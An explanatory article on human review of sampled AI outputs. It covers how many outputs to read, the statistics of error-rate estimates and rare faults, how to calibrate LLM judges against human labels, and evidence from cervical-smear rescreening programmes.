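# Human review of sampled AI outputs: how much to review, which cases to review in full, and how to settle conflicts with automated metrics

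## What is human review of sampled outputs for?

Human review of sampled outputs is a form of quality control for AI systems. Software scores all or most of a system's outputs, and people read a sample of them and grade it against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. Organisations use both because having people read everything costs too much, and because the software's scores can be wrong in ways that only a human reader notices.

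If a customer-support assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, reading them all at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, the full-time work of about twenty people. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes five deployed customer-support agents handling matters such as logistics, debt management and credit limits. Their developers combined automated judging with checks on agreement between raters and trials on live customers.

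### The automated scores

An automated metric is any score that a computer produces without a person. The cheapest kind is a rule check. In a refund example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, code checks whether the assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit and left the ticket marked as resolved. These checks are fast and repeatable, but they cover only what someone thought to write a rule for.

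Reference comparison checks an answer against a stored correct one. It can be brittle. For example, Anthropic describes a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". It is also a poor fit for support work. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, a paper from Meta, Luo and Gao (2026) point out that the same statement about delivery times can be right for one merchant and false for another.

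For questions of judgement, such as whether a reply explained the refund clearly, teams use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another system's outputs. It can grade free text, but its verdicts can vary from run to run, and it needs to be calibrated against human grades. The remaining source is user signals, such as complaints and thumbs-down clicks. These are sparse and self-selected, and a customer who received a confident wrong answer about a warranty may not know to complain.

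Most teams mix these methods with human reading. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build deployed AI agents. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation, 74% used human checking, 52% LLM judges and 42% rules. The sample was small and drawn largely from the researchers' professional networks. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly found that practitioners wanted automated evaluation but still relied on intuition, user feedback and experts.

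### Three jobs, three samples

People may review a sample of outputs to estimate the error rate, catch individual faults, or check the automated metric. A sample that serves one of these purposes well can be nearly useless for another.

To estimate the error rate, reviewers need a random sample, meaning outputs drawn by chance with known probabilities so that they can represent the whole. Suppose reviewers read 400 of a month's 100,000 answers, drawn at random, and find 20 faulty, for an estimate of 5%. A different 400 answers could give a different figure, so the estimate needs a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is 2.9% to 7.1%, or 2,900 to 7,100 faulty answers in the month. If the reviewers had instead read 400 answers that drew complaints and found 240 faulty,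 they could not have estimated the overall rate from that result, because it would describe only answers that drew complaints.

For the customers, though, those 400 random answers do very little. If 5,000 answers were faulty, the reviewers have found 20 of them. Catching faults calls for a targeted sample, made up of outputs that something marks as possibly faulty or costly. The obvious marker is a rejection by the LLM judge. Here is how an imaginary judge might treat the month's answers:

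| | Truly good | Truly faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 93,100 | 2,000 | 95,100 |
| Judge rejects | 1,900 | 3,000 | 4,900 |
| Total | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

Reviewers who read all 4,900 rejected answers would find 3,000 faulty ones, or about three in five, compared with one in twenty in the random sample. But they would miss the 2,000 faulty answers in the top row, which are false passes, meaning faulty outputs that a metric or a reviewer accepts. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide that describes its contents as "sharp opinions", explains that a classifier used to pick cases for review favours the kinds of problem it can already detect. The guide therefore advises keeping some random cases in every batch, though a small random batch can still miss a rare fault.

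Checking the automated metric needs a calibration set, meaning outputs that both the metric and people have scored. Two numbers matter most. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge accepts, here 93,100 of 95,000, or 98%. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it rejects, here 3,000 of 5,000, or 60%. (Many engineering papers treat the fault as the "positive" case, which swaps the two names.)

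A random sample of 400 answers is a poor calibration set because it contains only about 20 faulty ones, and a specificity of 60% measured on 20 cases has a margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points either way. Reading only rejected answers reveals false alarms but no false passes. It is better to sample randomly from the accepted and rejected answers separately, at different known rates, and weight the results to account for those rates. As a rule of thumb, hamel.dev suggests 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure, with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in the final test set where possible.

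The reviewers in this exercise should also grade before they see the judge's verdict. Luo and Gao keep the first human review blind so that the judge's score does not anchor the reviewer. The human verdicts then serve as reference labels, which are treated as correct even though reviewers make mistakes too.

Luo and Gao also show what can happen when nobody does this job. Meta had been running a panel of LLM judges on live business conversations for over a year when auditors first tested it against reviewed human labels. Luo and Gao measure a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus one (Youden's J, or the net detection rate), so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts carry no information scores 0. On conversations where the agent could have helped the customer but did not, the panel scored −0.022. Every component of the system had looked acceptable when measured separately,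 and the people working alongside the judges had been making up for the weakness. The score rose to 0.55 over repeated audits, but the team revised guidelines, judges and reviewer training in the same period, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one change.

A low J matters even to a team that only watches trends. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the true fault rate changes, the change in a judge's rejection rate is the true change multiplied by J. The imaginary judge above has a J of 0.58. It rejects 4.9% of answers when 5% are faulty, but only because its false alarms and false passes happen to nearly cancel. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the judge would reject only 7.8%.

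One round of review can serve more than one purpose if the team records how it picked each output. Pan and colleagues describe teams whose LLM judge attaches a confidence score to every response. Experts review the low-confidence responses to catch faults and a random sample of the high-confidence ones to check the judge.

### Before release or afterwards

A reviewer who catches a bad answer before release keeps it from reaching the customer. Catching it afterwards can lead to an apology, a reversed charge or a repair to the system, but the customer has already received it.

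Reviewing outputs before release delays them, and some systems can tolerate the delay. In one case that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent recommends fixes for running software and engineers decide whether to carry them out. In their survey, 66% of respondents could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. A live support chat mostly cannot, so it makes sense to split the 100,000 answers by action. Ordinary replies go out at once and reviewers read some of them later, while an unusually large refund waits until a person has reviewed it.

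Reviewing outputs before release helps only when the purpose is to catch faults. Estimates of the error rate or the judge's specificity are just as good if the review happens a few days later.

### Why high agreement can mean little

Teams often summarise a judge with one figure, raw agreement, which is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human reviewer give the same verdict. If we take the reviewers' verdicts as correct, the judge in the table agrees with them on 93,100 good answers and 3,000 faulty ones, which is 96.1% of the outputs.

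If that judge were replaced with a program that accepts every answer without reading it, the program would agree with the reviewers 95% of the time, because 95% of the answers are good. Its specificity would be zero, and it would let through all 5,000 faulty answers. Yet its agreement rate differs by barely one percentage point from that of the judge, which catches three in five faults.

Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, deals with this case. It asks how much two graders agree beyond what their overall habits of accepting and rejecting would produce by luck:

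κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the accept-everything program, expected agreement is 95%, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the judge in the table, reviewers call 95% of answers good and the judge accepts 95.1%. By chance, they would both accept about 90.3% of answers and both reject about 0.2%, so expected agreement is about 90.6%. Kappa is then 0.055 divided by 0.094, or about 0.59.

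Published results show the same drop from raw agreement to kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared LLM judges with experts and found a median raw agreement of 0.83. One study in its survey reported raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges. Llama 3.3 70B matched 66% of the labels on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers with objectively correct labels. Its kappa was 0.28, because coin-flipping would match about half the labels.

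Their most striking figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, so "85% agreement" corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction alone cannot explain a gap that large if, as the paper says, the labels divide evenly between the first answer, the second and a tie, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa near 0.78. The raw figure leaves out the items that people labelled as ties, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The two measures can be compared fairly only when both cover the same outputs.

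Kappa also has a weakness: it falls when faults are rare. If the imaginary judge keeps its 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity while the share of faulty answers falls from 5% to 0.5%, kappa drops from 0.59 to 0.21. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures. Collot and colleagues go further and argue that agreement measures are the wrong tool for choosing a judge, because the aim is correctness against a trusted label, not consistency between two graders.

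In one worked example, 83 of 1,000 outputs broke the rules. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) only because good outputs are so numerous, while A has the higher Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49).

The choice between A and B still depends on the job. For catching faults, A finds 16 more violations but flags 80 more outputs for people to read, which is worthwhile if a violation is serious but not if it is trivial. A is better for tracking changes over time because its J is higher. It is worse as an uncorrected estimate of the error rate, because A flags 19.6% of outputs and B flags 11.6%, while the true rate is 8.3%. Statistical methods can correct such an estimate, given a calibration set. A team can work all this out from sensitivity and specificity reported separately, but not from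 a single agreement figure.

### How much evidence there is

Trials of production monitoring are scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 "gray" literature such as vendors' websites and preprints. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate the monitoring in live production.

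The count partly reflects which sources the reviewers chose. They included 39 tool websites, which seldom report trials. But the academic literature is not much more reassuring. Of the 24 academic sources that present an approach, eight tested it in live production. For generative AI, which includes the support assistant, vendors' claims dominate. One company cites more than 4,000 teams as users, and another cites more than 10 billion monitored model outputs. These figures measure adoption and don't show whether the monitoring found the faults.

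The evaluations that exist mostly measure detection accuracy and speed. Few measure whether the people using the monitor worked better or whether the business gained. The review also covers all kinds of monitoring, from data pipelines to server load, so even less of this evidence concerns human reading of sampled outputs. Naveed and colleagues list how much production traffic to sample as an open problem.

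## How many outputs must people read to know the error rate?

If a support assistant gets one answer in twenty wrong, reviewers must read about 456 randomly chosen answers to know its error rate to within two percentage points, and about 1,825 to know it to within one. These numbers are nearly the same whether the assistant gives 100,000 answers a month or ten million, because precision depends on how many answers people read and hardly at all on the sampling rate (the share of answers they read).

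### Where the numbers come from

Suppose that a share p of the month's answers is faulty and that reviewers draw n answers at random. The faulty share in their sample will usually land near p without hitting it exactly. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the miss, is √(p(1−p)/n). In a reasonably large sample the misses follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The margin of error d is therefore

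d = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

and solving for n gives the number of answers to read:

n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / d²

Lu (2020) derives the same formula for radiation detectors in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a technical note from the US standards institute NIST. For the support assistant, p is 0.05 and d is 0.02, so n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. Because the formula squares d, halving the margin quadruples the number of answers to read, to about 1,825. At two minutes each, that takes 61 hours instead of 15. The formula does not include the volume of traffic.

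The formula needs a value for p, which is what reviewers are trying to find out. Lu's note uses a best guess, and last month's estimate will usually do. A bad guess can make the estimate less precise. If the true rate turns out to be 10%, 456 reads give a margin of ±2.8 points instead of ±2. A team with no idea of the rate can use 50%, which gives the largest possible answer (2,401 reads for ±2 points), but a support team whose assistant is wrong half the time has little need for an estimate that precise.

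A fixed margin of error doesn't work well when faults are rare, because two percentage points either way is useful around a rate of 5% but useless around 0.5%. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for setting the margin relative to the size of the rate. Two points is 40% of a 5% rate, and keeping that proportion takes about 4,800 reads when the rate is 0.5% and about 24,000 when it is 0.1%. At all three rates, reviewers can expect to find 23 or 24 faults, so the number of faults found limits how precisely they can estimate a low rate.

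Firms often set the sample size by how many outputs their staff can check, without writing down what error rate they are willing to miss. Prove AI, a vendor that writes about automated invoice processing, describes this pattern in invoice checking, though this is its impression and not a survey finding. Without a stated tolerance, a firm can't tell whether 200 checks are too many or too few.

### When the volume is small

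Traffic does matter once reviewers read a large part of it. Reading every output leaves no sampling error, and reading half leaves less than the formula implies. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the margin by √((N−n)/(N−1)), where N is the total number of outputs and n is the number read. It also reduces a required sample of n outputs to n / (1 + (n−1)/N).

For an error rate of 5%, the corrected numbers are:

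| Answers in the month | Reads for ±2 points | Share read | Reads for ±1 point | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 239 | 48% | 393 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 418 | 8.4% | 1,337 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 454 | 0.45% | 1,792 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 456 | 0.05% | 1,821 | 0.18% |

The finite population correction is small enough to ignore when reviewers sample less than about 5% of outputs. It helps a small operation only a little, since reviewers must still read nearly half of its 500 answers to estimate the error rate as precisely as a large operation can by reading one in every 220.

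### When reviewers find nothing wrong

Suppose the small team reads 50 of its 500 answers and all 50 are good. The margin formula doesn't work in this case, because an observed error rate of zero gives a margin of zero, even though the 450 unread answers could still contain errors.

It is better to ask how high the true rate could be and still produce a clean sample reasonably often. If each answer is faulty with probability p, the chance that all n are good is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n clean reads, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. For the team with 50 clean reads, that is 6%. (Correcting for the small volume brings it down to 5.4%, or 27 faulty answers among the 500.)

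Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, when surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The European Commission's guideline on product information for medicines also uses it, so if none of 3,600 trial participants had a particular side effect, the manufacturer must still allow for a rate of one in 1,200. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models, where ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers with 95% confidence takes 299 tests with no harmful answers.

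The simple formula also works poorly for small samples with one or two faults. For one fault in 50 outputs, it gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, but an error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each possible error rate against the spread expected if that rate were true. It runs from 0.4% to 10.5% for the same sample, so the simple formula's upper limit was also too low. Lu prefers Wilson's method or a close variant for samples of 40 or fewer, and recommends a separate adjustment, based on the Poisson distribution, when there are very few faults.

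The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data by computer, doesn't solve the problem for small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals at that size. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items.

A rule such as "review 10%" therefore gives very different precision at different volumes. At 500 answers a month, it means reading 50, and if reviewers find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. At 100,000 answers, it means reading 10,000, which takes 333 hours. That would estimate a 5% error rate to within about ±0.4 percentage points, a level of precision that few decisions about a support assistant need.

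### The chance of meeting a rare fault

Some faults matter even when they hardly move the overall rate. Say the assistant tells one customer in 1,000 that a refund has gone through when it has not. That makes 100 such customers a month. The chance that a random sample contains at least one case is one minus the chance that it contains none:

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If a problem affects 1 in 1,000 answers, a team that reads 500 randomly chosen answers a month has a 39% chance of seeing it in any given month, so in most months the team will see no sign of it. The team would have to read about 3,000 answers to raise that chance to 95%.

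| Answers read | Margin at a 5% error rate | Upper limit if none is faulty | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±6.0 points | 6% | 5% |
| 500 | ±1.9 points | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,825 | ±1.0 point | 0.16% | 84% |
| 3,000 | ±0.8 points | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns come from the same equation, solved for a different unknown in each. Clinical researchers use this equation to plan trials. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin* expected side effects in 6% of patients and calculated that it needed about 48 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

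Reviewers need to read many more outputs to measure how often a fault occurs than to find it once. In 3,000 reads, they can expect to find about three false refund messages, but finding three is consistent with a total for the month of anywhere from about 20 to about 290.

Showing that a repair has worked is even harder. Kaur compares two possible rates of a harmful output, one twice the other, and calculates how strongly 520 tests with no harmful output favour the lower rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, that result is about 14 times as likely under the lower one, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely. A team that cut its false refund messages from 0.1% to 0.05% of answers, then read 520 answers and found none, would learn almost nothing about whether the repair had helped.

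For this reason, Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise against using random samples to find rare failures. They suggest searching the logs for signals that accompany the failure, such as a particular sequence of tool calls, repeated attempts or an unusually long record. In the refund case, a reviewer could pull every conversation in which the assistant mentioned a completed refund but the payment system recorded none. This would find examples quickly, but reviewers would still need the random sample to estimate the rate.

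### Separate figures for separate groups

The sample sizes so far are enough to estimate one error rate for the whole assistant. A team that wants an error rate for each language must read a large enough sample in each. For eight languages, with a margin of ±2 points for each, that means reading up to 3,648 answers.

A single random sample includes few answers from small groups because it mirrors the traffic. If 2% of customers write in Portuguese, a sample of 456 answers will contain about nine in Portuguese. Even if all nine are good, the error rate in Portuguese could be as high as 28%. (The rule of three would give 33%, but it is a poor approximation below 30 reads.) To get ±2 points for those 2,000 Portuguese answers, reviewers would have to read about 372 of them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug safety, the rule of three also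 applies within age and sex groups, where each group's limit depends on its own number of patients.

An overall sampling rate can hide thin coverage of some groups. Prove AI points out that a 0.5% rate could mean reviewing 0.5% of invoices of every size, or 20% of those above $50,000 and about 0.05% of the small ones, where automatic reading tends to be weakest. Uneven coverage is legitimate as long as the team weights the results to account for it.

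### Faults with a common cause

Software tends to repeat its mistakes. An assistant that gives one customer the wrong warranty terms for a washing machine will probably give them to everyone who asks about that model. In a hypothetical example from Prove AI, staff check 200 of a quarter's 40,000 invoices and find three errors, all from one supplier's layout. The estimated error rate is 1.5%, but the true rate may be close to 0% for most suppliers and close to 100% for that one.

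If the 200 invoices were a true random draw, the estimate and its margin of error hold for the quarter as a whole even if errors cluster, because chance picked each invoice separately. Prove AI therefore goes too far in concluding that sampling arithmetic fails because it assumes errors are scattered independently. But the overall rate may not apply to any one supplier, or to the next quarter, when the supplier behind a cluster of errors may send twice as many invoices. Prove AI is right that a larger random sample is a poor remedy for a cluster, and someone should check that supplier's invoice layout instead.

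The arithmetic does change when reviewers draw answers in bundles. It is convenient to read whole conversations, since a reviewer who has understood the customer's problem can grade five replies almost as quickly as one. But the replies within a conversation tend to be good or bad together. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m−1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers in each bundle, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if answers in the same bundle are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always get the same verdict. Dividing the number of reads by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If reviewers read 100 conversations with five answers each and ρ is 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 500 reads give only as much precision as 250 independent ones. At a 5% error rate, the margin is then ±2.7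 points instead of ±1.9, and reaching ±2 takes about 912 reads.

The 500 answers from 100 conversations provide as much information as 500 independent observations if answers within a conversation are unrelated, but only as much as 100 if they are always all good or all bad. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which set the uncertainty between these extremes based on how strongly scores within each conversation are correlated. If all 500 answers are good, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.6% when the answers are independent but 3% when each conversation counts as a single observation.

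The loss of information can be large with real language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each, for 2,400 answers. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. When reviewers read only a few clusters, the usual correction also makes the margin of error too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters. Five conversations with 100 replies each would therefore be a poor basis for any estimate.

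### Change from week to week

A monthly error-rate estimate of 5% ± 2 points is precise enough for a report to management, but not for detecting that this week's update made the assistant worse. Spread over four weeks, 456 reads come to 114 a week, which gives a margin of ±4 points for each week and nearly ±6 points for the difference between two weeks.

The number of outputs a team must read to detect a change in the error rate depends on the smallest change worth detecting, the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of that size. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the example of a product line that normally runs at 10% defective, where the manager wants to catch a rise to 20%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 90% power, the manager needs to inspect 102 items, or 112 with a small correction.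 The same formula gives about 1,176 reads to detect a rise in the support assistant's error rate from 5% to 7%.

This calculation treats the old rate as known. If the team estimates both weeks' rates from samples, both estimates are noisy, and the team needs to read about 2,415 answers in each week. At two minutes per answer, that is full-time work for two people. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses 80% power for the same kind of calculation, which would cut the number to about 1,740. Large changes take far fewer reads to detect. A jump from 5% to 10% takes about 474 reads a week at 90% power.

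A small team can expect to notice when an update has broken something badly, but not when quality has dropped by a percentage point or two. A weekly test with a 5% risk of a false alarm will raise about two or three false alarms a year. Inspection plans that combine evidence across batches can do better than comparing each week only with the previous one.

### One answer per question hides inconsistency

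Reading one answer to each question gives a fair estimate of the error rate customers experience, since each customer also gets one answer. But two assistants with the same error rate can fail in different ways. Suppose the first always fails on 3% of questions and always succeeds on the rest, while the second has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. Both will show an error rate of about 3% in a random sample. If reviewers ask each question four times, the first assistant will give four good answers on 97% of questions and the second on 89%. Developers can fix the first assistant topic by topic, but not the second, because its failures are spread across all questions.

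In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote the prompts in groups of four closely related versions, ran each prompt six times, and calculated the chance that repeated runs would all be correct. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to get all four versions of a task right four times each, the average fell to 86%.

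Most of that drop came from varying the question. On a single version, the same five models got all four runs right 94% to 98% of the time. But if every error had been independent, a model with 97% accuracy would have got all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time. Real models lie between the two imaginary assistants. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Failing one version was also a weak predictor of failing the others. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20, and most families with any failures had them on just one version.

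The 86% figure doesn't predict how consistent models will be in customer support. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and more than half of them involve images, which caused most of the errors. Models may well be more consistent on routine questions about delivery times. But *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents as teammates, also found that average scores were stable while many individual results varied. Only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions, yet the models' average scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 from one repetition to another.

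A team that cares about consistency therefore has to test for it separately. It could take 50 questions from the month's random sample, ask the assistant each one four more times with slightly different wording, and have people grade the 200 new answers. This would show whether inconsistency is common across questions, but not whether the assistant answers any particular question reliably. Even after 16 good answers to one question, the assistant could still fail on it 17% of the time. The 200 new answers should stay out of the monthly error rate, because no customer received them and answers to the same question are not independent.

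## Do fixed rates such as 10% catch the errors?

A random 10% review cannot catch most errors, because reviewers never see about 90% of the faulty outputs and miss some of the faults in the rest. Practitioner guides often recommend reviewing 5% or 10% of outputs but rarely give evidence for the number. Records from two schemes outside customer support offer a test of the 10% rate. US laboratories reread at least 10% of the cervical smears that their staff first judged normal, and in Massachusetts people rescore 10% of the school essays that a computer marks in grades 3 to 8.

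### Where the 10% comes from

In a Pap test, a technician called a screener searches a slide of cervical cells under a microscope for cancer and its precursors. The US regulation *Standard: Cytology* (42 CFR 493.1274) requires a qualified person to review at least 10% of the cases that screeners read as negative. The laboratory must draw these cases at random, include some from patients at higher than average risk, and finish the review before it reports the results. The regulation falls under a 1988 law that governs US laboratories. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, says a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* story helped bring about that law by describing cut-rate "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush.

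The regulation gives no reason for choosing 10%, and two other sources that report fixed rates don't explain them either. When a group of US states began scoring school essays by machine, they planned to give about 10% of responses, chosen at random, a second score "as a precaution", according to Ravipati in *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans*. In a Chinese screening study, *Status and epidemiological characteristics of high-risk human papillomavirus infection*, experts rechecked 5–10% of the negative smears and 20% of the positive ones.

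US laboratories use other checks alongside the 10% review. A supervisor must confirm every slide that a screener reads as abnormal. When a patient is found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also review her negative slides from the previous five years.

### What rereading found

The share of faults that a review catches is the product of two numbers:

share caught = share of faulty outputs drawn × share of those that the reader recognises

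A random 10% draw sets the first number at about 10%, so even perfect readers would catch only about a tenth of the faults.

Reviewers can also miss many of the errors in the cases they review. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a trial of AutoPap, a machine that scans slides and picks out those most likely to contain abnormal cells. In routine manual rescreening, people missed 73% of the abnormal slides and found 11. When the machine chose the slides, they missed 34% and found 80. Routine rescreening cut the laboratories' overall miss rate by less than one percentage point, while machine-selected rescreening cut it by 5.7 points, more than a quarter of the total.

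The two arms involved different amounts of reading. Routine rescreening under the US rule covers at least 10% of negative slides. AutoPap picks at least 15% of all the slides it processes for a second manual review, according to the FDA's approval notice, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998). If both arms kept to these minimums, people reread at least one and a half times as many slides in the machine arm. The extra reading explains only a small part of the sevenfold difference.

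The rest has two sources. If each miss rate counts only the slides that people reread, the routine draw contained about 41 abnormal slides (11 is 27% of 41) and the machine's draw about 121, three times as many. The readers also recognised 2.4 times as large a share of the abnormal slides in the machine's draw. Perhaps AutoPap tends to pick slides with abnormalities that are easier to see, or perhaps people look harder at a slide that a machine has flagged.

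These counts include the mildest category, "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance". For low-grade lesions and worse, routine rescreening missed all of them and machine-selected rescreening missed 58.8%, though few such slides came up for rereading. The trial was fairly broad, with slides from five clinical laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

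A Brazilian study separates the two causes of failure more directly, because experts later read every slide. In *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade* (Amaral, Santos and colleagues, 2003), two pathologists separately examined 2,750 smears that a university laboratory in Campinas had read as negative, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found 84 abnormal smears. The random 10% review had not included 72 of these, and its reviewers recognised only six of the 12 it did include.

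Flawless reviewers would therefore have found 12 of the 84 cases, or 14%. Reading the sampled slides more accurately could have added six cases, while reviewing more slides could have added up to 72. Six of the 84 were high-grade lesions, the kind that most needs treatment. The 10% sample included only one of these, which the reviewers found.

### Looking briefly at everything

Amaral and colleagues also had senior technicians look at all 2,750 smears for one minute each. The technicians found 62 of the 84 abnormal smears, including all six high-grade lesions, but raised 36 false alarms.

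Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, ran a similar comparison on 6,135 smears from community clinics in Goiânia. They added a third method, in which staff reread negative smears from patients with clinical risk factors. Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, compared a 10% review with a quick pass over 3,067 negative samples in São Paulo. The number of missed abnormal smears that each method found was:

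| Study | Random 10% | Chosen by clinical risk | Quick look at every smear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campinas, 2,750 negative smears | 6 | not tested | 62 |
| Goiânia, 6,135 smears | 7 | 32 | 132 |
| São Paulo, 3,067 negative samples | 22 | not tested | 77 |

The random 10% review in Goiânia found no high-grade lesions. Tavares (2007), in *Efficiency of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, the thesis behind that study, reports that the 10% reviewers recognised seven of 13 abnormal smears (53.8%), close to the 50% in Campinas. Both studies rest on small numbers, and the true share in Goiânia could be lower because nobody checked the smears that every reader had called negative.

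The quick pass takes more time in total than the 10% review. In Goiânia, it took twice as long and found 19 times as many cases. When Utagawa and colleagues timed their reviewers, each "60-second" look took between one and a half and just over four minutes, including changing the slide and recording the result.

A quick review also misses abnormalities that a full rereading would catch. In São Paulo, the 10% review actually covered 370 samples, and full rereading found abnormalities in 5.9% of them. The quick pass found abnormalities in 2.5% of all 3,067 samples. If the 370 were typical, fully rereading every sample would have found about 180 abnormal ones, so the quick pass probably missed more than half. It still found more than the 10% review because it covered every sample.

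Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a consultant's comment to a US federal advisory committee, denies that rapid review brings any measurable, lasting improvement in screening. The Brazilian results do show a measurable gain, but they leave open whether it lasts, because the Campinas reviewers had at least 15 years' experience, trained for two months, and did no more than 40 quick reviews a day, before any other work. British laboratories adopted the method widely nonetheless. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that by 1999 every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used it.

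For the support assistant, the nearest equivalent is a cheap automated check of all 100,000 answers. A person skimming each answer for ten seconds would need about 278 hours a month, not much less than the 333 hours needed to read 10% of them properly. Nobody has shown that people can spot a wrong warranty term in ten seconds, and a wrong term may look exactly like a right one.

### Choosing what to reread by risk

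Reviewers who can read only a tenth of the outputs can choose a tenth that contains more errors. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* tested this by grouping smears according to the 11 clinical sources that sent them.

In that 1998 study, laboratory staff reread every negative smear from sources where more than 20% of smears were abnormal, and 5% of the negative smears from other sources. The false-negative fraction was 5.9% in the high-risk groups, compared with 3% in a random 10% of all negative smears, so targeting roughly doubled the yield. Choosing smears by clinical risk also found more cases in Goiânia. It took twice as long as the random 10% but found 32 cases instead of seven, a little over twice as many per hour.

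Doubling the yield is a modest gain when the starting point is so low, and it does not always happen. In an earlier comparison by Baker, Melcher and Smith, described by Amaral and colleagues, review of a random 10% of cases found 26 missed abnormalities, review of clinically indicated cases found 24, and a quick review of all cases found 161. Baker and colleagues suggested that screeners make no more errors on high-risk patients than on others, even though lesions are more common among high-risk patients. A useful risk marker has to predict where the first check misses errors, which may not be where errors would do the most harm. Large refunds are risky for a support assistant, for example, but if its developers have already tested that topic heavily, the unnoticed errors may be in its answers to routine delivery questions.

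A 1999 evidence summary from the US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research predicted that the 10–15% of slides ranked most suspicious by the automated screening system AutoPap would contain 70–80% of the abnormal slides that people had missed. A random sample of the same size would contain 10–15% of them on average.

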